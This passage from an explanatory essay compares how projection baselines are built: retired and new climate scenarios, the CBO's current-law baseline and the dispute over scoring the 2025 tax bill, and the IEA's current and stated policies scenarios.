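The next round of coordinated climate modelling (CMIP7) has no successor to RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026), who designed the new scenarios, judged that SSP5-8.5's emissions had become implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, a forum summary of Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), adds that cheap renewables and batteries have made heavy use of coal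 for electricity implausible.

The new set also drops the single no-policy baseline. Its scenarios assume less climate policy than now, about the same or more. Van Vuuren and colleagues anchored the medium scenarios to current policy. In the one that keeps current policy, warming reaches around 2.9°C, according to the forum summary. The high scenarios are meant for exploring high-end risks. Even Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, describes the new top scenario as exploratory and not meant as a reference case.

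Uncertainty about the climate system means that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 even under a lower top emissions scenario, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from a consortium of modelling groups.

In May 2026 President Donald Trump declared "good riddance" to RCP8.5 on social media. A Carbon Brief *Factcheck* (2026) found that his posts made false claims about the scenario and the IPCC. The IPCC assesses research that uses the scenarios, but research groups design and retire them. RCP8.5 was retired partly because governments adopted climate policies, but this does not show that the scenario was a mistake in 2011, because it assumed no such policies. Its implausible coal use is a better reason to object to it, since that would be a flaw even if no government had acted.

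The low end of the range has moved as well. UNEP measures the "emissions gap" between what countries have pledged and what a temperature goal would require. Its older 1.5°C scenario assumed that deep cuts began in 2020, which did not happen. Its 2026 edition uses a new scenario in which deep cuts begin in 2025 and warming overshoots 1.5°C for longer. The executive summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the gap in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, assuming that countries carry out all their pledges, including those conditional on outside support. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the old scenario, so the change of scenario alone reduced it by more than a third.

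### Projections that name their measures

Governments that report emissions projections to the UN climate convention use the labels "without measures", "with measures" and "with additional measures", which are harder to misread. The European air-pollution guidebook uses the same three steps. A projection "without measures" leaves out every policy introduced after a chosen starting year. The additional measures are planned policies, which the convention's guidelines define as options under discussion with a realistic chance of being adopted. Under the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, a country that reports projections must provide the "with measures" version and may add the other two.

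These labels still leave room for judgement. Suppose a country introduced a carbon tax in 2008. A "without measures" projection that starts from 2010 includes the tax, but one that starts from 2005 excludes it. A "without measures" projection can therefore include earlier climate policies. The 2005 start makes the country's policies appear to have achieved more, because the tax then counts towards the difference between the projections with and without measures. But readers can at least see from the label that it refers to policy and ask which policies are left out, which they can't see from "business as usual".

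UNEP's Emissions Gap Reports also state their assumptions, giving one warming figure for current policies and another for pledges carried out in full. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and RTL Today's *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026) gives those for 2026.

| Edition | Warming by 2100, current policies | Warming by 2100, pledges kept in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
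| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The warming projected under countries' pledges fell by 0.3°C in 2025. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the fall to changes in its methods and expected the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, said that little of the fall came from the latest pledges, according to Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming says UN* (2025). A year later the projection rose back to 2.6°C, which Olhoff blamed on the formal US withdrawal and upward revisions to estimates of past emissions.

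Changes of this size can therefore result from revised methods. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, roughly as much as the change in methods lowered the projection in a single year.

### Why projected warming fell

When governments signed the Paris Agreement a decade ago, the world was on course for around 4°C of warming, according to Dawn. Current policies are now projected to lead to 2.8°C. If policy caused the fall, the earlier projections described a danger that people then reduced, but if the old scenarios were never realistic, they overstated the danger.

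The choice of starting scenario accounts for some of the apparent improvement. Projected warming falls by 2.2°C if the comparison runs from RCP8.5's 5°C to 2.8°C, but by only 1.2°C if it starts from 4°C. About 1°C of the larger fall, or nearly half, therefore comes from starting with RCP8.5. The share is smaller if the comparison uses the IPCC's 2014 central estimate for RCP8.5, which was about 4.3°C for the last two decades of the century. The fall is then 1.5°C, of which only about 0.3°C comes from the choice of scenario. The 4°C figure is also ambiguous, because "on course for" could refer to the policies of 2015 or to no policy at all.

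Policy, technology and changes in methods account for the rest. UNEP's 2026 summary cites both policy and technology. Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, and there is evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. UNEP does not say how much each contributed, and it may be impossible to separate their effects cleanly.

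Part of the difficulty is that the reduction in warming credited to policy depends on whether policy is counted before or after technology. In a hypothetical case, warming would be 4°C with neither new policy nor cheaper technology, 3.6°C with the policy alone, 3.4°C with the technology alone and 2.8°C with both. The policy is credited with 0.4°C if it is counted first and 0.6°C if it is counted second, because a carbon tax achieves more when there is a cheap alternative to coal. Either figure is defensible, and the technology's share is 0.8°C in the first case and 0.6°C in the second.

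Policy also helped to make solar power cheap. German subsidies created a large early market for solar panels, Chinese industrial policy helped manufacturers expand, and costs fell as production grew. An analyst who credits cheap solar power entirely to technology assumes that panels would have become just as cheap without those governments' support.

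## Current law and current policy: the US Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has much less choice about which policies to count than researchers who design climate scenarios, because Congress has written most of the rules for CBO's baseline into law. Congress created this nonpartisan office in 1974 to serve its budget committees. Each year CBO projects federal revenue, spending, deficits and debt for the current year and the next ten. According to CBO, the baseline gives lawmakers an outlook for the budget under current laws and a benchmark for deciding whether a proposed bill breaks Congress's own budget rules.

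The danger in this case is growing federal debt. Congress receives CBO's projections and is best placed to respond to them, but CBO has to assume, with some exceptions, that Congress will not respond.

### What section 257 requires

The main rules are in section 257 of the Deficit Control Act of 1985. Under the text in Budget Counsel's *Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985*, CBO starts from the laws already enacted and assumes that taxes and benefit programmes will operate as those laws specify. The section then makes several exceptions:

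- Most programmes that spend more than $50 million a year continue after the date on which they legally expire.
- Benefits that people are entitled to by law continue in full, even if the fund that pays for them runs out.
- Excise taxes that feed a trust fund, such as the fuel taxes that pay for roads, continue at their current rates.
- Spending that Congress approves one year at a time, including most military spending, continues at this year's level and rises with inflation.

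No such exception applies to other taxes. If an income-tax cut and a food-aid programme both expire next year, the tax cut ends in the baseline but the food aid continues. This difference became important in 2025.

CBO makes its own economic projections, but the Concord Coalition, a budget watchdog group, notes that CBO has little independence in the rest of the baseline.

### Why CBO does not predict Congress

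CBO could make its baseline a better forecast by guessing what Congress will do, but the baseline would then be a poor benchmark. Suppose CBO expected Congress to cut taxes by $500 billion and included that cut in its projections. A bill making the cut would appear to cost nothing, a bill cutting taxes by $300 billion would appear to save $200 billion, and leaving taxes alone would look like a tax rise. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, published in January 2001, gives this reason for leaving out future laws, stating that any attempt to include them "would undermine the usefulness of those numbers".

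As a nonpartisan office, CBO would also find it hard to defend a forecast of legislation, because it would have to publish its view of which party will win the next elections and which promises the winners will keep. Its readers include the lawmakers whose behaviour it would be forecasting, and they might feel less need to close the deficit if CBO projected that they were about to do so.

CBO's baseline combines a forecast of economic growth, inflation and interest rates with a fixed assumption about Congress. CBO (2012) describes the result as "not intended as a forecast of future outcomes".

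### How far "current law" departs from the law

Representative Ben Cline, a Republican on the House Budget Committee, asked CBO to list every way its "current law" baseline departs from current law. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) reports that the required departures in the January 2025 baseline add $3.1 trillion to projected deficits for 2026–2035, before interest.

| Assumption | Effect on deficits, 2026–2035 |
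|---|---|
| Expiring programmes continue | +$1.8 trillion |
| Benefits and transport spending continue in full after trust funds run out | +$1.7 trillion |
| Expiring excise taxes continue | −$0.4 trillion |
| Total | +$3.1 trillion |

Food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program accounts for $1.1 trillion of the first line. Most of the second line, $1.4 trillion, is Social Security benefits for retired workers and survivors. By law these benefits come out of a trust fund, which CBO expected to run out in 2033. After that, the programme's revenue would cover only about three-quarters of the benefits it owes, but the baseline includes them in full.

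The assumption that Social Security will keep paying full benefits is probably right, since it is hard to imagine Congress letting pensions fall by a quarter overnight. But Congress wrote this assumption into the rules, and it makes projected debt higher than it would be under the law as written. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, reports in *CBO's February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) that debt in 2036 would be $3.4 trillion lower, a difference of 8.1% of gross domestic product (GDP), if Social Security paid only what its revenue covers.

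The $3.1 trillion excludes CBO's largest departure from current law, its assumption that annually approved spending will continue. Congress approves much of the government's spending for one year at a time, so under a strict reading of current law, the army would go unpaid once this year's money ran out. CBO says that leaving out such future spending would reduce projected deficits by tens of trillions of dollars and make the total less useful as a guide to future borrowing. The Council on Environmental Quality had the same objection to a no-management baseline.

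In other cases CBO has to assume that the law will be carried out as written. A 2010 law orders automatic spending cuts, known as sequestration, when new legislation adds to the deficit. Congress frequently blocks these cuts, but CBO has said that its baseline does not assume Congress will continue to do so.

The baseline therefore assumes that Congress will rescue Social Security, which it has not yet had to do, and that it will not cancel automatic cuts, although it regularly does. Neither a strict reading of the law nor a forecast of what Congress will do would produce that combination. "Current law" is a convention, and readers have to look up what it assumes. When a bill would renew a programme that the baseline already continues, CBO makes this easier by typically giving both the cost of renewal relative to the law as written and any additional cost relative to the baseline.

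### Counting half of a proposed rule

The executive branch can also change the budget by issuing regulations or altering how it runs a programme. CBO counts the full effect of a regulation once the administration has made it final. If the administration has formally proposed a change but not completed it, CBO typically counts 50% of the effect it would have.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost $40 billion. CBO adds $20 billion to projected deficits when the administration publishes the proposal. It adds the other $20 billion if the rule becomes final, or removes the first $20 billion if the administration drops the proposal.

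This amounts to giving the response a probability of one half in the formula that turns projections into a forecast. CBO says it does this because it is uncertain whether the change will happen and what its outcome would be. The fraction will be too low for a rule that is almost certain to take effect and too high for one the courts will probably block. But CBO does not have to judge the administration's intentions case by case, and the baseline can never be wrong by more than half of the estimated effect.

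CBO takes a change into account only if there is a "clear, official, and public action" behind it, such as a proposed rule. A forecaster would have given at least some weight to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign promise of higher tariffs, but a campaign promise does not meet CBO's test. CBO therefore based its January 2025 projections on the tariffs in force on 17 January, three days before Trump took office. CBO (2026) reports that customs duties brought in $195 billion in fiscal 2025, more than twice the amount it had projected, and that almost all of the difference came from tariffs the administration imposed after 20 January.

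### One tax bill, two scores

In 2017 Congress cut income taxes for individuals until the end of 2025. As that date approached, Republicans wanted to make the cuts permanent through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule bars such a bill from raising deficits beyond the period it covers, which ended in 2034 for this bill. The Senate's budget plan also let the bill's tax section, Title VII, add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over that period.

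Whether Title VII met these conditions depended on the baseline. In CBO's baseline, the 2017 tax cuts expired on schedule. Senator Lindsey Graham, who chaired the Senate Budget Committee, adjusted the Senate's baseline to reflect "current policy" on taxes, which extended 26 provisions of the 2017 law (CBO 2025). The International Energy Agency, by contrast, uses "current policies" to mean something closer to current law.

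CBO estimated the bill's effect on deficits against both current law and current policy. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (Swagel, 2025), a letter dated 29 June from CBO's director to Senator Jeff Merkley, gives both results for the tax section. *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) gives both for the whole bill. A plus sign means larger deficits over 2025–2034.

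| | Against CBO's baseline | Against the Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tax section (Title VII) | +$3.5 trillion | −$0.3 trillion |
| Whole bill | +$3.3 trillion | −$0.5 trillion |

The signs are easy to confuse because CBO uses a minus sign for a smaller deficit, while the table in CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* uses it for a larger deficit.

The gap between the two columns is about $3.8 trillion in both rows, which is the cost of the 26 provisions. If $D$ stands for the deficits in CBO's baseline, in trillions of dollars, then projected deficits with the tax section in force are

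$$D + 3.5 = (D + 3.8) - 0.3$$

The left side starts from CBO's baseline and the right side from the Senate's. Both lead to the same deficits and debt. The scores differ only because the two baselines make different assumptions about what would have happened without the bill.

The tax section broke the $1.5 trillion limit and raised deficits after 2034 when measured against CBO's baseline, but did neither when measured against the Senate's. The Hill's *CBO says tax piece of GOP megabill could violate Senate Byrd Rule* reports Graham's argument that extending the cuts would continue current policy and so would not add to the deficit. Households' tax rates would stay the same if the bill passed and rise if it failed. Section 257 lends this view some support, because renewing food aid costs nothing against the baseline, and a Republican could reasonably ask why renewing a tax cut should cost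 trillions.

House Budget Committee Democrats opposed the Senate's approach, calling it a gimmick in their *Current Policy Baseline Explainer* (2025). They argued that Republicans had deliberately set the 2017 tax cuts to expire in 2025 because permanent cuts would have broken the Byrd rule. Some Republicans cited the 2012 extension of President George W. Bush's tax cuts as a precedent for using a current-policy baseline. The Democrats replied that the official estimate for the 2012 law had used a current-law baseline and put the law's ten-year cost at $4 trillion.

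Changing baselines between the two votes can hide much of a tax cut's cost. Suppose a tax cut costs $400 billion a year. Congress first passes it for eight years, and CBO scores it against current law at $3.2 trillion. Just before it expires, Congress extends it for ten more years and scores the extension against current policy, at zero. The extension costs the government $4 trillion that appears in no bill's score. Using current law both times would avoid this, as would using current policy both times if Congress scored the original cut as permanent.

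The Democrats' objection is strong against switching baselines, but weaker against using a current-policy baseline at all. The Senate's baseline was probably the better forecast, because Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers and wanted to keep the tax cuts. But CBO's baseline better measured the cost of extending them, since in 2017 Congress had counted their cost only through 2025.

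Trump signed the bill on 4 July 2025. CBO estimated that the final law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over 2025–2034, relative to CBO's January 2025 baseline.

### The cut-off date

A baseline that holds policy constant must do so as of a particular date. For the budget outlook released on 11 February 2026, CBO (2026) based its economic forecast on trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and on laws and economic developments as of 3 December. It based its budget projections on the laws in place on 14 January. It projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal 2026 and debt of 120% of GDP in 2036. Higher tariffs reduced projected deficits by $3.0 trillion over 2026–2035.

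Nine days after the release, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not impose tariffs under the emergency law he had used for many of them. In March, CBO estimated that the ruling would add $2 trillion to deficits over 2026–2036, according to *The Treasury may need to borrow an extra $1.6 trillion to cover* (Pringle, 2026). Within a month, the outlook had lost about two-thirds of the contribution from tariffs.

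The ruling was foreseeable, since lower courts had already found against the tariffs. But CBO does not try to predict court decisions, so it gave the possibility no weight in its February baseline.

The March estimate also soon became out of date. It left out the 10% import surcharge that Trump had imposed on the day of the ruling under a different law, which limited the surcharge to 150 days. CRFB calculated that the surcharge would raise $35 billion in that time, but more than $900 billion by 2036 if Congress extended it or the administration replaced it with something similar. In an April interview, CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, said the tariff changes might add $1.1 trillion to deficits over ten years, but cautioned that CBO was not yet comfortable making a long-term estimate (Bloomberg Government, *CBO Chief Says Tariff Changes May Boost Deficit $1.1 Trillion*, 2026).

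Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had predicted that new tariffs would leave revenue in 2026 "virtually unchanged". In August, Fortune (2026) reported that CBO expected tariff revenue for the year to be $250 billion below its earlier projection and the deficit to reach $2.1 trillion. Tariff refunds to importers may explain part of the shortfall.

### Alternative scenarios

On the day CBO released its outlook, CRFB published an alternative in which debt reaches 131% of GDP in 2036. CRFB assumed that the Supreme Court would strike down the tariffs and that Congress would permanently extend the temporary parts of the 2025 tax law and the expired health insurance subsidies. After the ruling, CRFB's *SCOTUS Tariff Ruling Could Add $2.4 Trillion to the Debt* estimated the effect of losing the tariffs alone. Including CBO's own projection and the Social Security figure, there are four projections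 of the same debt.

| Assumption about policy | Debt in 2036, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Social Security pays only what its revenue covers | about 112% |
| CBO's February 2026 baseline | 120% |
| The same, without the tariffs and with nothing in their place | 125% |
| The same, with temporary tax cuts made permanent and health subsidies revived | 131% |

The range is 19 percentage points, and none of it comes from uncertainty about growth or interest rates. Of the 11 points between CBO's baseline and CRFB's scenario, about 5 come from the court's ruling and 6 from what Congress might do next.

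CRFB's scenario is not a forecast either. All three of its assumptions push debt up, and it includes no new tariffs, spending cuts or tax rises to push it down. In an earlier version, published in CRFB's *CBO's February 2024 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2024), debt reached 116% of GDP in 2034 under current law and 131% if Congress extended various expiring policies. Congress did extend the 2017 tax cuts, the most expensive of those policies. Yet CBO's February 2026 baseline, which includes the extension, has debt at only 120% in 2036. A larger economy in dollar terms and new tariffs, a response the scenario had left out, had offset much of the cost.

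CBO has also published alternatives to its baseline. One in its 2012 outlook assumed, among other changes, that Congress would cancel scheduled spending cuts and prevent a 27% drop in what Medicare paid doctors. Deficits in that alternative averaged 5.4% of GDP over 2013–2022, against 1.5% in the current-law baseline, so the official baseline showed projected deficits less than a third as large as those under existing policies. The baseline depended on austerity that few people expected Congress to accept in full, and within a year Congress had made most of the Bush tax cuts permanent.

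### From a $5.6 trillion surplus to a $6.2 trillion deficit

In January 2001 CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion over 2002–2011. By 2006 these would have been enough to pay off all the public debt available for repayment. Instead the government ran deficits totalling $6.2 trillion, according to CBO (2011), which used an estimate for the final year. The cumulative balance was $11.8 trillion lower than projected.

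New laws account for $8.5 trillion of the change, or 72%. Congress cut taxes by $2.8 trillion, raised annually approved spending by $2.9 trillion and added $1.4 trillion to benefits and other programmes. Interest on the extra debt cost another $1.4 trillion. The remaining $3.3 trillion came from the economy and from technical factors, such as how much tax a given amount of income yields. On this accounting, the surplus would have been about $2.3 trillion without the new laws. CBO's projection was still far too optimistic on its own assumptions, but the error was $3.3 trillion rather than the full $11.8 trillion.

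CBO calls the split "only a very rough approximation". It uses the estimate made when each law passed, even where later evidence contradicted it. The 2008 bank rescue, for example, appears as $189 billion of new spending, although by 2011 CBO thought it would cost $19 billion.

The split also makes the causes look easier to separate than they are. Congress passed the bank rescue and the stimulus laws of 2008 and 2009 because the economy was collapsing, and it would probably have passed none of them if the economy had grown as CBO projected. Neither heading quite fits these three laws, which make up about $850 billion of the legislative total.

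The projection itself may have encouraged some of the other laws. In its 2001 outlook, CBO noted that candidates in the 2000 elections had debated how to use the growing surpluses, and warned that policies "will almost certainly change". A large tax cut became law that June. By January 2002 the projected surplus had fallen to $1.6 trillion, and CBO attributed about 60% of the fall to new legislation. People who expect a surplus have a reason to spend it, so forecasting one can help prevent it, just as a warning can help prevent the harm it predicts.

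The 2001 outlook also gave a small chance that the budget would be in deficit in 2006 "even without policy changes". The government did run a deficit that year, of $248 billion, but CBO later attributed $633 billion of the change from its 2001 projection to new laws. Without those laws, the government would have had a surplus of about $385 billion, so the 2006 deficit is not evidence that CBO's small probability was too low.

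### Judging a projection after the law has changed

CBO uses the same reasoning to check its accuracy every year. It takes an old projection, adds the estimated effects of laws passed since, including the interest on any extra borrowing, and compares the result with what happened:

$$\text{error} = \text{actual deficit} - (\text{projected deficit} + \text{estimated effect of later laws})$$

CBO's adjusted June 2024 projection of the fiscal 2025 deficit was about $2.0 trillion, and the actual deficit was $1.8 trillion. The $214 billion error was 0.7% of GDP, compared with an average absolute error of 1.1% for projections of 1985–2024.

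When CBO measures the accuracy of its projections, it adjusts for new laws but usually not for new decisions by the administration, because their effects can be hard to isolate. The effects of the 2025 tariffs therefore count as projection error, even though CBO had deliberately not tried to predict the tariffs. CBO also published a version without customs duties. Its January 2025 deficit projection was $101 billion too high with them and $13 billion too low without them. The second figure is a fairer test of what CBO had tried to forecast.

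CBO's projections can be wrong even after they are adjusted for later laws. For fiscal 2023, CBO underestimated the deficit by $1.0 trillion, or 3.9% of GDP, after that adjustment. Laws passed after the projection had changed the projected deficit by only about $14 billion. Among other things, CBO overestimated income tax revenue and underestimated spending on interest and student loans.

The method depends on estimates of what each law does, and these can be badly wrong. During the pandemic, Congress created a tax credit for employers who kept paying their staff. Official estimates showed the credit costing nothing in 2023, but employers continued to file claims for earlier years, and CBO thinks the government paid out more than $100 billion in 2023. CBO counts mistakes in its estimates of later laws as part of the measured error, which is reasonable, since Congress relied on those estimates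 when it voted.

Few other fields could easily copy the method, because it relies on estimates that CBO made at the time for most of the laws that change the budget. Nobody had a comparable set of estimates for the responses that slowed Ebola in West Africa.

CBO (2024) evaluated the projections it made each spring from 1984 to 2023. Its deficit projections were more accurate in the short term than in the long term. They tended to be too high, as did its longer-term debt projections. Its near-term errors were about the same size as the administration's. CBO's *Accuracy of Projections* reports that the agency has also overestimated revenue, by an average of 1.2% for the coming budget year and 5.6% for the sixth year of a projection. Overestimating revenue makes projected deficits too small, so CBO presumably overestimated spending by more.

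On average, then, CBO has somewhat overstated the deficits that would occur if Congress passed no new laws. This does not show whether actual deficits will be lower than the baseline, because new laws also affect them. In the decade after 2001, new laws alone added $8.5 trillion to deficits.

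## Current policies and stated policies: the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) decides for itself which policies to count, whereas CBO follows a statute. The Paris-based agency publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every autumn, and governments, energy companies and investors use it to judge how much fuel and electricity the world will need. It contains several scenarios instead of a single baseline. For the Current Policies Scenario and the Stated Policies Scenario, the IEA's analysts start from today's policies and project their effects. They build a third scenario, Net Zero Emissions by 2050, by working backwards from a target.

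The IEA insists that none of its scenarios is a forecast, but many readers want one. Since 2025 there has been a political dispute over which of the first two scenarios should be treated as a forecast.

### Which measures count

The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) limits the Current Policies Scenario to measures "formally written into existing legislation and regulation". The scenario leaves out further changes, even those a government has announced. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted, and official strategy documents that "indicate the direction of travel", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*.

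Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explain that the agency includes an announced plan in its Stated Policies Scenario only if it judges the plan likely to be carried out. For official targets, it considers whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow a country to meet them, and when. It does not assume that countries will achieve aspirational goals such as those of the Paris Agreement.

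Suppose a government has a target of 100 gigawatts of wind power by 2035. It has enacted funding for 40 gigawatts and drafted a law to fund the rest. The Current Policies Scenario would include about 40. If the IEA's analysts thought the law would pass but the grid could connect only 70 gigawatts in time, the Stated Policies Scenario would include 70. The agency's Announced Pledges Scenario, in which countries meet their main energy and climate targets in full and on time, would include all 100. The IEA left this scenario out of the 2025 *Outlook* while waiting for countries to submit new climate pledges.

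The Stated Policies Scenario therefore contains a forecast of whether governments will do what they say. CBO typically avoids that forecast by counting half the effect of any proposed rule. The IEA's method uses more information, but outsiders cannot easily check its judgements, and a government that dislikes the results can accuse the agency of bias.

Evans and Nam list measures that the Current Policies Scenario omits. Among them are:

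- the latest national electricity plans of Japan and South Korea
- planned emissions trading schemes in Brazil, Turkey and India, and the extension of China's scheme to more industries
- EU countries' pledges to phase out coal
- any extension of the clean-energy targets of US states such as California
- further tightening of efficiency rules for buildings, appliances and vehicles in the EU, China, India, Australia, Japan and elsewhere.

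The entry on California shows that the IEA and US budget analysts use "current policy" differently. A US "current-policy" baseline would extend California's targets past their expiry, but the IEA's "current policies" do not include an extension until the state enacts one. The IEA's scenario is therefore closer to CBO's current-law baseline. It may follow the law more strictly, since CBO has to assume that Congress will renew most large programmes. Policies can run out in the IEA's scenario, but someone who learned the term from the 2025 tax debate would expect it to be the scenario in which least changes for households and firms.

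### Slower technology as well as fewer policies

The IEA's *Context and scenario design* explains that the two scenarios share the same assumptions about population and economic growth. They differ in more than policy, however, because the IEA also assumes that new technologies face higher barriers in the Current Policies Scenario. It lists insufficient infrastructure, a lack of institutional capacity or finance, and the absence of continued policy support as possible reasons for slower uptake.

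In the Current Policies Scenario, the world's power sector adds about 540 gigawatts of solar panels a year until 2035, roughly the current rate. Yet the IEA reports that new installations of renewables as a whole set a record in 2024 for the 23rd year in a row. Enacted law alone does not obviously stop that growth, since companies in many places install solar panels because they are cheap.

The caution has some basis. Annual investment in electricity generation has risen by almost 70% since 2015, to $1 trillion, while spending on grids has risen at less than half that pace, to $400 billion. Wind and solar farms increasingly have to switch off because the grid cannot take their power. If governments do nothing more about grids, solar growth could well stall in some countries, but a decade with no growth in the world's annual additions is still a strong assumption.

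The IEA could separate the two effects by running a third version that includes only enacted measures but uses the lower technology barriers of the Stated Policies Scenario. The difference between that version and the Stated Policies Scenario would be the effect of the additional policies, and the rest of the gap would be due to the barriers. Without such a run, nobody can say how much of the gap would close if governments carried out their plans.

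The comparison with CBO fails here because CBO combines current law with its best estimate of the economy, whereas the IEA combines enacted law with what it calls a "generally cautious perspective" on technology. RCP8.5 similarly combined policy with other assumptions, though its assumptions were much more extreme.

### What the two scenarios project

The *Outlook* of November 2025 gave these results.

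| | Current Policies Scenario | Stated Policies Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 | 2.9°C | 2.5°C |
| Oil demand | rises to 113 million barrels a day in 2050 | levels off at 102 million around 2030, then slowly declines |
| Gas demand | grows until 2050 | grows until about 2035 |
| Coal demand | starts to fall before 2030 | already at or near its peak, then falls faster |
| Electric share of new car sales | levels off at around 40% after 2035 | above 50% by 2035 |
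| Growth in energy demand to 2035 | 15% | 8% |

The difference of 0.4°C is half the full range of Climate Action Tracker's four estimates.

People in the Current Policies Scenario use more energy without being better off, because efficiency improves more slowly and cooling the same room takes more electricity. The IEA adds that slightly higher prices sometimes lead people to use less energy, for example by driving shorter distances.

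The current-policies scenario is not a no-action scenario either, because existing laws and falling costs change the energy mix considerably even if governments add no new policies. Renewables meet the largest share of the growth in energy demand to 2035, and Evans and Nam report that they become the world's largest source of energy before 2050. Coal use ends up a fifth below its current level.

Which scenario is more worrying depends on the reader. Gas companies plan to add 300 billion cubic metres of annual liquefied gas export capacity by 2030. In the Stated Policies Scenario, 65 billion cubic metres of the supply available that year has no buyer. In the Current Policies Scenario, China and Europe buy more and the surplus disappears, so a gas exporter could find this scenario more reassuring, even though it has 2.9°C of warming. It is more worrying for an oil-importing country, because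 oil prices rise and companies have to develop new projects supplying 25 million barrels a day by 2035 to meet demand.

### Dropped in 2020, restored in 2025

The Current Policies Scenario was a regular part of the *Outlook* until 2020, when the IEA dropped it during the pandemic, saying it was "difficult to imagine" such a path "prevailing in today's circumstances". For the next five years, the Stated Policies Scenario was the one that assumed the least policy, and many people came to treat it as the baseline.

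The agency's official reason for restoring the older scenario is that the world has now passed through both the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Evans and Nam attribute the decision to heavy pressure from the Trump administration, and cite a *Politico* report from July 2025 about months of public frustration among its officials. The Institute for Energy Research, a US group that welcomed the change, credits Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who threatened to suspend US funding unless the agency reformed its methods. US pressure is probably the real cause, since a critic and a supporter of the decision both point to it. They differ on the US share of the IEA's budget, which Carbon Brief puts at 14% and the institute at 18%.

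There was a respectable case for bringing the scenario back, whatever its origin. By 2025 the United States was cutting support for wind, solar and electric cars, which showed that a government's stated plans can be a poor guide to what its successor will do. Measuring how much depends on plans that are not yet law requires a scenario that leaves them out. The scenario would have served this purpose better if the IEA had kept the technology barriers unchanged.

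*Politico* also reported that some Republicans complained that the IEA had discouraged investment in fossil fuels by publishing projections of near-term peaks in demand. If they are right, the projections can help to fulfil themselves. Oil companies that expect demand to peak drill fewer wells, oil becomes scarcer and more expensive, and drivers have more reason to buy electric cars. A projection of rising demand could also help to fulfil itself, by encouraging companies to build so much capacity that fuel becomes cheap. CBO's surplus projection of 2001, by contrast, may have made itself less likely to come true.

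### Which scenario is more realistic

The National Center for Energy Analytics, a US think tank, had criticised the 2024 *Outlook* for assuming in every scenario that countries would achieve various energy transition goals, and said that none of the scenarios showed the world continuing along the path "that was actually unfolding". *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (Atkinson, Sieminski and Mills, 2026) calls the 2025 edition a "consequential recalibration". In its press release, *NCEA Report Finds Partial Return to Realism in IEA's World Energy Outlook* (2026), the centre presents the restored scenario as a marked improvement but says that important assumptions and risks still need more attention. The Institute for Energy Research goes further and calls the Current Policies Scenario "a much better baseline" for investors.

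Some of this criticism conflates different scenarios. The institute says that the IEA's projection of a peak in oil demand before 2030 rested on the Announced Pledges Scenario. But according to Evans and Nam, the 2024 *Outlook* projected that coal, oil and gas would all peak before 2030 under the Stated Policies Scenario, which does not assume that countries keep every pledge. A critic can still think the IEA expects governments to carry out too many of their plans, but that is a weaker criticism than saying it assumed every plan would succeed.

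However, Evans (2026) writes in *IEA* that the Current Policies Scenario "amounts to an assumption" that governments everywhere abandon the plans they have laid out. Energi Media's *IEA Puts 'Poison on the Menu' But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario* quotes Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, calling it a "zombie scenario" in which the momentum of the energy transition "evaporates".

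"Abandon" is too strong if the scenario is a benchmark. CBO leaves out bills that Congress is about to pass, and nobody takes this as a prediction that Congress will reject them. But the word is fair when someone uses the scenario as a forecast, because it would come true only if governments around the world dropped their plans or failed to carry them out.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely it is that every plan fails. Suppose ten countries each have a plan with an 80% chance of going ahead, and that the outcomes are independent. On average, eight will go ahead. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten million. The chance that all ten succeed is only 11%, so a scenario that counted every plan in full would also be a poor forecast, though a much closer one. In reality the outcomes are linked, because a recession or a worldwide turn against climate policy could stop many plans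 at once. This makes wholesale failure much more likely than one in ten million, but the link would have to be very strong for it to be the most likely outcome.

The claim about the path "actually unfolding" is half right. World consumption of oil, gas and coal reached record highs in 2024, and the continued growth of oil and gas in the Current Policies Scenario fits that trend. But the scenario departs from the trend for newer technologies by holding solar additions flat and keeping the electric share of car sales in the United States and India at its present low level. The IEA says it rejects the label "business as usual" because, in parts of the energy system, that would mean change continuing at its present pace.

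Many people treat the Stated Policies Scenario as the agency's forecast. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook* calls it the IEA's "central case". A podcast host at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy said he had thought of it as the closest approximation to where the world may be heading, then asked whether that view was wrong. It seems the better guide of the two scenarios, but it leaves out anything that governments have not yet proposed and does not allow for a government reversing a law already in force.

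### How earlier outlooks turned out

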